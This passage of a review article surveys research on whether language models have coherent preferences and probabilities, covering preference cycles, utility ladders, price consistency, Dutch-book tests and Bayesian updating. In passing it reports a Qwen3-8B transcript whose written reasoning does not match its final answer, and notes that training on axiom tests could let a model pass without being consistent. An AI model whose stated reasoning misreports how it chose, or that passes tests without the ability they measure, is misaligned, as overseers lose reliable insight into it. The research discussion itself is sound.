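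GPT-4o's utilities were similar when the questions were asked in seven different languages, contained typos, labeled the options differently, or followed pages of unrelated code. What a model is being used for seems to matter more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing this context shifts models' preferences between countries, and questions whether exchange rates are fixed properties of a model.

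Some cycles seem to persist despite these controls. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Inconsistencies remained after controlling for the order and labels of the options.

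The paper's main test is strong stochastic transitivity. If a language model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Not all random utility models satisfy this condition, although the paper states that they do. The condition holds if every option's utility varies by the same amount, but Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes, so their utility model can violate it. A majority cycle like the one above is stronger evidence, because no Thurstonian model can produce one.

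### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

Ajayi and colleagues reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a "ladder" of seven steps. After checking the ladders with GPT-5.5, they kept 100.

*Incoherent Values?*, a set of slides from MINT, the laboratory that ran the study, gives an example. In the original outcome, step 4, a human is happy for ten minutes. At step 1 the person feels only a faint flicker of contentment, and at step 7 they feel happier than they ever have before.

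Models first chose between steps of the same ladder. Excluding the one base model, they preferred the better step 97.3% of the time on average. Models then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each pairing of a ladder with an alternative, and 3,000 curves for each model. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. On average, only 59.5% of curves passed, or 62.8% without the base model.

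GLM-4.5 Hybrid, from the Chinese company Z.ai, failed on happiness and the alligator. It chose the person's happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. If the model ranks the same steps correctly when it compares them directly, a different ranking of the kinds of happiness can't explain these drops.

A fall like this doesn't always create a cycle in the model's majority choices. If the win rate drops from 90% to 80%, the model still usually prefers both steps to the alligator. But it does conflict with the random utility condition that Song and colleagues tested:

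P(step 4, step 3) + P(step 3, alligator) − P(step 4, alligator) ≤ 1.

If the model always prefers step 4 to step 3, the first term is 1, so the model must choose step 4 over the alligator at least as often as it chooses step 3 over the alligator. A real drop in that rate from step 3 to step 4 would then rule out every random utility model, including the Thurstonian one.

Two facts help reconcile these results with the rarity of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. First, each curve has six steps, and a fall at any of them fails the whole curve. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a chance of about 8% per step would be enough to produce the 59.5% pass rate. Second, a ladder deliberately puts similar outcomes next to each other, while a random draw from 500 outcomes rarely puts similar ones together.

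Outcomes are also easier to order when they differ in number. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for saving different numbers of people or animals, and found an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the number saved and its utility. Each fit used thousands of answers, which smooths out odd choices in particular pairs. Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that could vary only in quantity, and looked at each comparison separately.

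### Reasoning and size

Six models in the study ran both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant upward trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
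| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

With reasoning on, five of the six models produced a larger share of curves that never fall, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid produced a smaller share. Larger models did not score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored above the full-sized GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off. Two small models without a reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 8B (60.0%) and Ministral 3B (58.2%), did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on.

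This is only weak evidence against the idea that coherence simply grows with size, because the study tested just one family, GPT-5.4, at several sizes. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this might itself make preferences more coherent.

The last two columns of the table make the benefit of reasoning less clear. In all six models, fewer curves showed a significant upward trend with reasoning on. A flat curve passes the main test because it never falls. For example, a model that always saves the alligator has a win rate of 0% at every step. Its choices are perfectly coherent, but they reveal little about whether it responds consistently to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, also has notably flat average curves. Some of its lead may come from having strong preferences between the ladders and the alternatives,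 so that one more step up the ladder rarely changes its choice.

### Could the falls be noise?

One objection is that a model can fail the main test because of noise alone. Ajayi and colleagues compared each step with each alternative 20 times. If a model samples its answers independently and two neighbouring steps each have a true win rate of 50%, their observed rates will be equal about 12.5% of the time, and the higher step will score lower about 44% of the time. If all seven steps had a true win rate of 50%, fewer than one curve in a hundred would pass, even though the model's preferences contained no contradiction.

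Three other measures show that models respond to the ladders. The closest curve that only rises or only falls explains 93% of the variation in win rates on average, which suggests that most falls are small compared with the overall trend. (This measure also gives a perfect score to a curve that falls all the way, which is the wrong direction.) Of the curves, 77% have a statistically significant upward trend. In 95% of cases, knowing the step helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. These results are all compatible with a consistent but noisy model, so they don't answer the objection. The paper also defines, but gives no results for, two measures that would address it more directly: how often a resampled curve would never fall, and how many falls are too large to be due to chance.

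A better reply is that the researchers used temperature 0. The 20 trials were ten repeats of each of two prompts, one for each order of the options. Without reasoning, a model at temperature 0 should nearly always give the same answer to a repeated prompt, so there is very little sampling noise and the 44% figure doesn't apply. Most falls must come from a change in the model's preferred answer to at least one of the prompts.

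That change can still be tiny. If a model's probability of choosing happiness over the alligator slips from 51% to 49% in one order, all ten answers to that prompt flip and the win rate drops by 50 percentage points. Temperature 0 therefore removes random variation but exaggerates small differences in preference. Ajayi and colleagues note that win rates were usually near 0 or 1 and describe the models as committing decisively, but at this temperature even a model with very weak preferences would look decisive. The repeated answers also make the trend test results look stronger than they are, because the tests treat the 20 trials as independent.

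Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas their models did much better on life and species than on religion or personal freedom. But noise causes more falls where the options are closely matched, so it may affect some subjects more than others. Also, only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion, and only three concern personal freedom.

The study shows that small changes in wording can switch a model's choice from the better option to the worse one, even when the model can identify which is better. It does not show how strong the conflicting preferences are. Reading the token probabilities, where companies release them, would help to measure their strength.

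### Moral choices under a budget

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used GARP, which avoids fitting a particular utility function. He asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 further rounds, each model chose one of 100 sets of five ratings, all of which met a budget constraint. In one round, for example, twice the first rating plus the other four had to equal 12, so raising the first rating by one point meant lowering the others by a total of two. In other rounds, Seror measured some of the ratings from the opposite end of the scale, so that models also had to trade off disagreement.

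Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated agents that chose at random from the same menus. Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of the simulated agents, and about two would be expected to by chance. The answers therefore have some structure, but most of the models were not clearly more consistent than random choice. The highest CCEI was only 0.417, for an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Seror warns that the index probably understates consistency, because a menu of 100 random options may not include the one a consistent model would choose.

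Choosing from such a long list of options is also an odd way to express a moral opinion. Several models always picked "Option 1", and one from Mistral wrote that its choice was random. Size did not predict success here either, since Llama 3.2 1B passed and Llama 3.1 405B did not. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may handle the task better.

For the seven models that passed, Seror estimated an ideal answer to each question. The estimates were all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale, and he reads them as largely neutral moral views. Random choices would probably also give estimates near the middle.

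### Putting a price on preferences

Some AI systems use a language model to estimate what a customer wants, then choose on the customer's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the prices that models state for this purpose are consistent with each other. They described a customer's preferences and asked models for the most the customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another.

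Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $500 for flight X and $420 for flight Y. X costs $400 and Y costs $350, so X is $100 below the customer's limit and Y is $70 below. When the model compares the two offers directly, its answer should be that Y would have to be $30 cheaper to match X. If its answer is that Y could cost $20 more and still match X, it has also reversed which flight is the better deal.

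Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 such questions, 15 times each. They gave each item the dollar value that best fit the average answers, then tested whether the remaining errors were larger than sampling noise could explain. This addresses the objection to the ladder study, because random variation between answers can't by itself cause a model to fail.

All six models failed. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Direct comparisons disagreed with the separately stated prices in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest statistically significant disagreements but the largest errors on hotels, so its count may be low only because its answers were noisier, which makes disagreements harder to detect.

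Most of these disagreements did not change the preferred offer. Clear reversals ranged from one in 48 comparisons each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B to six in 48 for Claude Opus 4.8. A system that only needs to pick the better of two offers can therefore tolerate much more inconsistency than one that adds up dollar values.

A model could fail this test without violating any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Ford and colleagues assume that an item is worth the same number of dollars however much the customer has already spent. This would be false for a customer who values each remaining dollar more as their money runs out, though that effect seems unlikely to explain errors of 45% on a hotel room. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences, not reporting their own. People's stated prices change with the wording of a question too, and Ford and colleagues did not ask people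 the same questions, so the study cannot show whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

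## What does passing or failing an axiom test show about a model?

If a model passes an axiom test, its answers fit at least one utility function over the options the researcher described. If it fails, no single utility function fits all its answers. Neither result shows how the model makes its choices or what it will do in other situations.

### Many utility functions fit the same answers

Suppose u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. If a model chooses a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but not over a 70% chance, its u($40) could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. It would choose a 60% chance of $100 over the sure $40 if u($40) were 0.55, but not if it were 0.65. More questions would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show how the model values amounts outside the test, such as $1 million.

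The answers also don't show which feature of the options the utility function depends on. A model that picks $30 over $20 may favour money, larger numbers, or whatever answer the questioner seems to expect. Asking it to choose between paying $20 and paying $30 would separate the first two explanations. The third is harder to rule out, because the questioner presumably expects the model to pay less.

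The third explanation deserves attention because, in a transcript published by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B reasoned its way to "Indifferent" and then chose $30 over $20. In its reasoning, the model wrote that an AI has no personal preferences, then went back and forth over whether the user expected it to pick the larger amount or was testing whether it knew that it couldn't really choose. A researcher who saw only the answer would record a preference for more money, which is consistent with every axiom, but the reasoning alone would suggest no preference at all. The mismatch means that the written reasoning did not determine the answer, so neither is a safe guide to what the model prefers. A single transcript can't show how often this happens.

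A consistent agent can have false beliefs as well as bad aims. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy all the axioms of subjective expected utility even if its probabilities and utilities are both terrible. For example, a financial adviser who is sure every bank will fail next month can still choose consistently.

### Description and mechanism

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them or whether it wants anything. Ku and colleagues make a similar distinction using the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In one of Marr's examples, a cash register gives the same total whatever order the cashier enters the items, as the rules of arithmetic require. A customer can check this without knowing whether the register contains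 gears or a chip.

A language model could pass an axiom test in several ways. It might have something like a stored ranking of the options, or it might calculate expected values. Economics textbooks teach the second method, so using it reveals little about a model's aims, just as a good exam result reveals little about a student's. On an easy test, choosing the larger number may be enough to pass.

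Evidence about how a model chooses has to come from something other than axiom tests. For example, Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activations, which shows that the activations contain information about those utilities. To show that the model uses this information to choose, a researcher would have to alter the activations and find that the choices changed to match.

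How much the mechanism behind a model's choices matters depends on the meaning of "rational". *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a "deflationary" sense, in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, from a "representational" sense, in which its behaviour must also arise in the right way from states such as beliefs and desires. Axiom tests are good evidence of deflationary rationality if consistent choice is what the system is for, but much weaker evidence of representational rationality.

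### Predicting choices in new settings

People often want to know a model's utility function to predict what it will do next. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who points out that one can always fit a utility function to a set of choices. They argue that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases.

This kind of prediction has limits even for an ideal agent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI that always maximises expected utility and knows exactly what its decisions do in the setting where people have observed it. They also assume that the observers can measure the utility it is maximising. In their example, the AI chooses treatment X over treatment Y because X helps 60 patients in 100 and Y helps 40. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives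 everyone a blood pressure that only 40 patients in 100 had before.

Among those 40 patients, X helped all of them and Y helped 20. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond to either treatment at this blood pressure, and the AI could believe that a treatment would help all of them or none. So it could estimate that X helps anywhere from 40 to 100 patients and Y anywhere from 20 to 80. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit every observation. In one, X helps 80 patients and Y helps 20. In the other, X helps 40 and Y helps 80, so the observers can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

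Observers could rule out a treatment if the new setting were more like the old one. If 90 patients in 100 already had this blood pressure, and X helped 70 of them while Y helped 30, the remaining 10 patients could not reverse the order. Observing the AI in several settings also narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. The same is true if the AI pursues an unobserved goal, unless the observers can assume a link between that goal and the one they measured.

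These are worst-case results because they allow any beliefs that fit the data, however odd. Someone who knows that a language model was trained on the medical literature can probably guess better than the worst case, but that guess relies on knowledge of the model's training, not on the axioms.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found a similar problem in practice. It estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, first from 15 standard tests in behavioural economics and then from the models' play in three games, such as one in which players decide how much to take from a shared resource. The preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but estimates from one game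 did help to predict choices in the others. A researcher who wants to know how a model will behave in a negotiation should therefore probably observe it in a similar situation.

### Training on the test

Penalising violations during training, as Andrews proposes, would make the same tests less informative afterwards. A model might pass because training had made its preferences more consistent in general, or only because it had learned to answer questions of this kind consistently, and the test wouldn't show which.

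Suppose that 90% of models with stable preferences pass a test, and 10% of models without them. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has stable preferences by nine. If training on similar questions raises the pass rates to 98% and 70%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.4. (These numbers are invented, but any training that helps the second group much more than the first will have this effect.)

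Testing a model on unfamiliar problems can show whether it has only memorised answers. The Llama model that Buchanan and Foster trained kept its new attitude to risk on unfamiliar portfolios, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But the new questions had the same form as the old ones. The evidence would be stronger if the model showed the same attitude when choosing insurance or comparing job offers. Andrews suggests having a second model invent new problems based on the first model's earlier results. This would make memorising answers less useful, though the problems would still need to vary in kind.

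### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The cycle could have several causes, and a researcher can check for each:

| Possible cause | What to do | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Repeat each question many times, or read the token probabilities | The model's usual choices form a ranking |
| Position bias | Ask each question in both orders | The choice follows the position or the letter |
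| A changed role or context | Ask all three questions with the same role, wording and preceding text | The cycle disappears within each context |
| Real inconsistency | Do all of the above | The same cycle keeps coming back |

When a model answers with a single token, random noise is the easiest cause of a failed test to rule out, because the token probabilities contain no sampling noise.

Context is a harder case, because it isn't always clear which differences should count. Andrews counts a reversal between two wordings of the same problem as a violation, but tests different roles separately. This seems right, because a new role, unlike a new wording, can be a reason to choose differently.

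Even a recurring preference cycle may reflect poor reasoning about consequences rather than conflicting preferences. The two are harder to tell apart when a decision has effects over several rounds. A model that takes as much as it can from a shared resource might give no weight to the other players' outcomes, or it might have failed to predict that the resource would run out. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences together with several features of the decision process, including how often the model looks only one round ahead and how strongly it tends to repeat its last action. This approach predicted new choices better than assuming that the model planned perfectly.

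### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A tired accountant who makes a mistake in a sum still knows how to add. Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to language models and warn that a model may fail to behave rationally because of the wording of a question or the method of evaluation. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The cipher was equally simple in both cases, so the failures on unlikely strings don't show that GPT-4 couldn't apply it.

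The distinction between competence and performance is harder to apply to preferences. A cipher has a correct answer, but if a model prefers the alligator in one wording and the happy person in another, there is no correct answer to show which choice was the mistake. One could treat the answers a model gives after reasoning as its real preferences. Ajayi and colleagues suggest something close to this, because reasoning helped most on subjects where models were already fairly consistent, as if it gave them access to values they already had. But a model could also form a preference while reasoning, and form a different one next time. For someone who relies on the model's decisions, it hardly matters which kind of failure led to a bad choice.

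### Whose preferences does the test measure?

A language model can play many characters, and some researchers think it has no single identity behind them. If so, an axiom test measures whichever character the prompt brings out.

In another of Tak and colleagues' transcripts, Qwen3-8B was prompted to act angry and offered the same $20 or $30. It wrote that the user wanted it to pretend, considered how an angry person would react, and answered "Indifferent" because the anger would make it stop caring. This is evidence of how the model portrays anger, but only weak evidence of what it would choose without the role. A violation can even show that a model is playing its role well, since a model imitating a typical person should sometimes make the Allais choices.

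It is therefore better to judge a model together with its prompt. Playing two characters with different preferences doesn't make a model inconsistent, any more than an actor is inconsistent for playing a miser one night and a gambler the next. The character worth testing is the one people will rely on. Buchanan and Foster test models without a role because people who delegate decisions can't specify their preferences for every situation in advance, so the model's default preferences will determine what it does in the remaining situations. A company that sells a retirement adviser should test the model with the adviser's prompt.

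Testing without the prompt isn't a substitute, because a role can affect consistency as well as preferences. Chen and colleagues found little change when GPT-3.5 took on roles of different ages or levels of education. But Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. A role also doesn't reliably produce the preferences it describes. When Abels and colleagues gave models 24 personas with different priorities, the models' play broadly reflected those priorities, but how closely it did so varied by model, game and preference.

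### Redescribing the outcomes

As with the Allais choices, a defender of the model can respond to almost any violation by describing the outcomes in more detail. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The defender can say that getting A after turning down B is a different outcome from getting A after turning down C. Doing the same for B and C gives six outcomes instead of three, each appearing in only one comparison. The preferences then no longer form a cycle, and no other set of answers to these questions could have formed one either.

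Sometimes a redescription of this kind is reasonable. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome imagines a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because that would then be cowardly. Maurice can say that staying at home is worse when the alternative is mountaineering, so his preferences don't really form a cycle.

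Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence works if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to go mountaineering. Position bias can't be defended this way, because $100 listed first is no better than $100 listed second. It is less clear whether regret can justify the Allais choices. A model that answers one question and then stops has no later moment to feel regret, though it might be choosing for a user who could regret the outcome later.

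This constraint prevents redescription from making the test impossible to fail. But it means we have to decide which preferences are reasonable before we can say whether an agent has broken an axiom, and people will disagree about the difficult cases.

Requiring a redescription to make a new prediction also helps. Tak and colleagues found that models would sell a mug for less than they would pay to buy one, perhaps because the models took the question about selling to mean that the owner wanted to get rid of the mug. To test this explanation, the researchers told Qwen3-4B in one version that it wanted to get rid of the item, and in another that the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. The model asked for more in the second version, as the explanation predicts, but still less than it would pay as a buyer, so the redescription explains at most part of the gap.

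### Do norms of coherence apply to language models?

All of this assumes that inconsistency is a fault in a language model, which not everyone accepts. A toaster is never irrational, because the standards of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues call such things "arational", and ask whether language models are arational too or can be irrational, like a person who holds contradictory beliefs.

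They argue that whether a model has beliefs, and whether it should be consistent, depends on its training. A false belief is defective, so an internal state counts as a belief only if part of its function is to be true. Developers train a base model solely to predict text, so a false representation that improves its predictions is not defective. A base model therefore has no beliefs in this sense, even if it represents the world. It also has no reason to be consistent, because the text it learns from is full of contradictions. But if developers then train the model to be truthful, being true may become part of the function of its internal states. The world contains no contradictions, so the model should then avoid them too.

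The same norm then applies to the model's degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues measure these by asking the model a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, its degree of belief is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

Both norms apply to a chatbot, because its developers first trained it to predict inconsistent text and then to be truthful. If it contradicts itself, it may be incoherent or it may be accurately predicting such text, and its answers alone don't show which. Ajayi and colleagues similarly suggest that models may be least consistent in their values on religion and personal freedom because they faithfully reproduce disagreements in their training text.

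Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate the two by training a model from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control. In a first experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities followed the degree of inconsistency in the text. They see this as mostly supporting the idea that rational norms influence the model, but we would also expect this result from a model that only predicts text.

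Their argument about beliefs doesn't carry over directly to preferences. Beliefs should fit together because they are all about one world, but there is nothing similar that all of an agent's preferences have to match. A better argument for consistent preferences is that many models act on someone else's behalf. If a model that trades for a client has cyclic preferences, the client can lose money to a money pump, even if the model itself has no reason to be consistent.

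## Are a model's probabilities coherent, and does it update them by Bayes' rule?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms take probabilities as given, so accurate forecasting is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to pass every test of them.

### Good choices with bad probabilities, and the reverse

Suppose an agent always picks the lottery with the highest expected utility when given the odds, but assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It still satisfies all four axioms, because its view of the weather doesn't affect how it ranks lotteries with stated odds.

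Another agent might have coherent probabilities but never change them. It starts by thinking that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, sees it land heads ten times in a row, and still thinks both are equally likely. This agent can satisfy the axioms too, although by Bayes' rule it should now be more than 99.9% sure that the coin has two heads.

Conversely, an agent could prefer apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and still update perfectly. A trader could exploit these preferences with a money pump. But Bayes' rule contains no utilities, so the preferences don't stop the agent from assigning the right probability to every event, given its evidence.

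### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. If the weather agent treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it, meaning no set of bets at those probabilities guarantees a loss to whoever stated them. A tester can therefore check for coherence by looking for such bets, without knowing which events will happen.

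In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked a model about a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833.

A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges, for about 0.261 in total, and sell the model a third of a ticket on the wide range for about 0.272. If the return lands in the wide range, it also lands in one of the narrow ones, so the payouts cancel. The bettor keeps 0.011 whatever the stock does.

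In general, let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. The bettor's profit is

b₁(x₁ − p₁) + b₂(x₂ − p₂) + … + bₙ(xₙ − pₙ),

where xᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. Andrews and Sarkar have a computer find the stakes that make the worst-case profit as large as possible, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1.

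This guaranteed profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent, and no smaller changes would be enough.

### How coherent are models' forecasts?

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events. They asked about each event in a separate conversation, as different users might, and did this for 100 combinations of a stock and a date.

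The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with 0.199. On average, making Mistral's 14 probabilities coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The other 13 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B additional questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply. This raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than doubling it. Adding questions can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. Sets with more logical links between the events still produced more incoherence.

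Irrelevant details also mattered. In some versions, the person asking mentioned, for example, that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these additions made the model significantly less coherent, and some increased its incoherence about tenfold.

One of the two most damaging notes was a hunch that the probability was around 70%. This result is harder to interpret, because a hunch could be weak evidence. If one user has a hunch that a stock will rise and another has a hunch that it won't, a model may reasonably give each user a slightly higher probability for the outcome they expect, although the two probabilities won't add up to 100%. A note about a phone battery is irrelevant to the question, so it can't justify a change in the same way.

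Random variation explains very little of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions identically in all five runs, and averaging the runs improved coherence only modestly. But asking about all 14 events in a single prompt removed nearly all the incoherence.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference in forecasts about politics, technology and other public events. They used 30 scenarios to check three requirements: two wordings of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, and an event should never get a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. For example, a film can't be more likely to score above 95% on a review site than above 90%.

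In separate conversations, the three models tested broke most of these requirements more than half the time. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in only one.

The models can therefore apply the laws of probability when related questions appear together, but they don't seem to use a single set of probabilities across conversations. This matters when a company combines a model's answers to thousands of questions asked separately.

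### Are coherent forecasts more accurate?

Andrews and Sarkar also compared the forecasts with what the stocks did. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

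Some of the newer models may have seen the actual returns in training. A model that had memorised them would be both accurate and coherent, which could explain part of the correlation.

Coherence is also mathematically linked to accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues. That result implies that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better (lower) Brier score whatever happens. The agent that gives rain and no rain 0.6 each will score (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 whether or not it rains. If it changed both to 0.5, it would score 0.25 either way.

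The guaranteed improvement can be small. For answers as incoherent as Mistral Small 3.2's, it is about 0.003, while the gap between the best and worst models was 0.019. The rest of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since a model that is better at estimating one probability should be better at estimating related ones.

Training a model to be accurate can also make it more coherent. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for forecasting outcomes correctly and found that it became more coherent, although they hadn't rewarded coherence. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models without using outcomes, first on artificial text and then on further text generated automatically, and the models' probabilities gradually became more coherent.

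A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be useless, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### Do models change their probabilities by the right amount?

Bayes' rule has a simple form when there are two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the first is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true).

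Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the prior, likelihoods and posterior from the models' own probabilities. For example, they measured how likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or with Jane Austen. They then inserted a sentence about preferring social observers and measured the two probabilities again. They also measured how likely the model was to produce that sentence after each author's name. If the model starts with even odds and the sentence is three times as likely after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, Bayes' rule says the new odds should be three to one in Austen's favour.

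They compared the expected and actual changes, on a logarithmic scale, in 6,460 cases for each model. The correlation between the two rose from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion. Across all the models, this correlation was strongly related to the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.91).

But a model can have a perfect correlation and still always update too little, and on average all the models did update too little. The largest Qwen model changed its log odds by about half as much as it should have. At exactly half, evidence that should move a model from even odds to nine to one would move it only to three to one, a probability of 75% instead of 90%. Even this model updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases.

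Imran and colleagues tested only base models, which may be imitating inconsistent writers when they update badly. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found no improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Fluri and colleagues measured the size of the errors, which can give worse scores to models that make more confident predictions.

Bad starting probabilities can also be mistaken for bad updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin tosses. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their errors came from poor starting probabilities, which mattered less as the tosses accumulated. The tosses also affected the models' predictions more than explicit statements about the coin's bias did. That could be reasonable for someone who doubted the statements,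 but not for someone who knew they were true.

### Beliefs that drift without evidence

A Bayesian expects their probability for a claim to be the same, on average, after seeing new evidence as before. With the coin that may have two heads, a first toss has a 75% chance of raising the probability of two heads from 1/2 to 2/3, and a 25% chance of lowering it to 0. The average is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 1/2, the same as before the toss. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

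*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in 2024, using artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. The review *Everything Is Prediction* mentions a related failure, in which models' predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt. The order should not matter if it carries no information.

Kim and colleagues tested the property on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Answering repeatedly also made the model less accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, its accuracy fell from 78% with a single answer to 50% with repeated answers.

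They tried two fixes. First, they put up to five answers the model had given separately into the prompt, which reduced the drift and, with five answers, brought accuracy back to 78%. Second, they trained the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones.

The effect was mixed for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The model's average calibration error on the common-sense questions fell from 0.107 to 0.067 with the training and five earlier answers. But its error on a set of science questions rose from 0.125 to 0.194 with the training and one earlier answer.

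Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian updating. For example, a model that is always certain of the same wrong answer satisfies the property because its probabilities never change.

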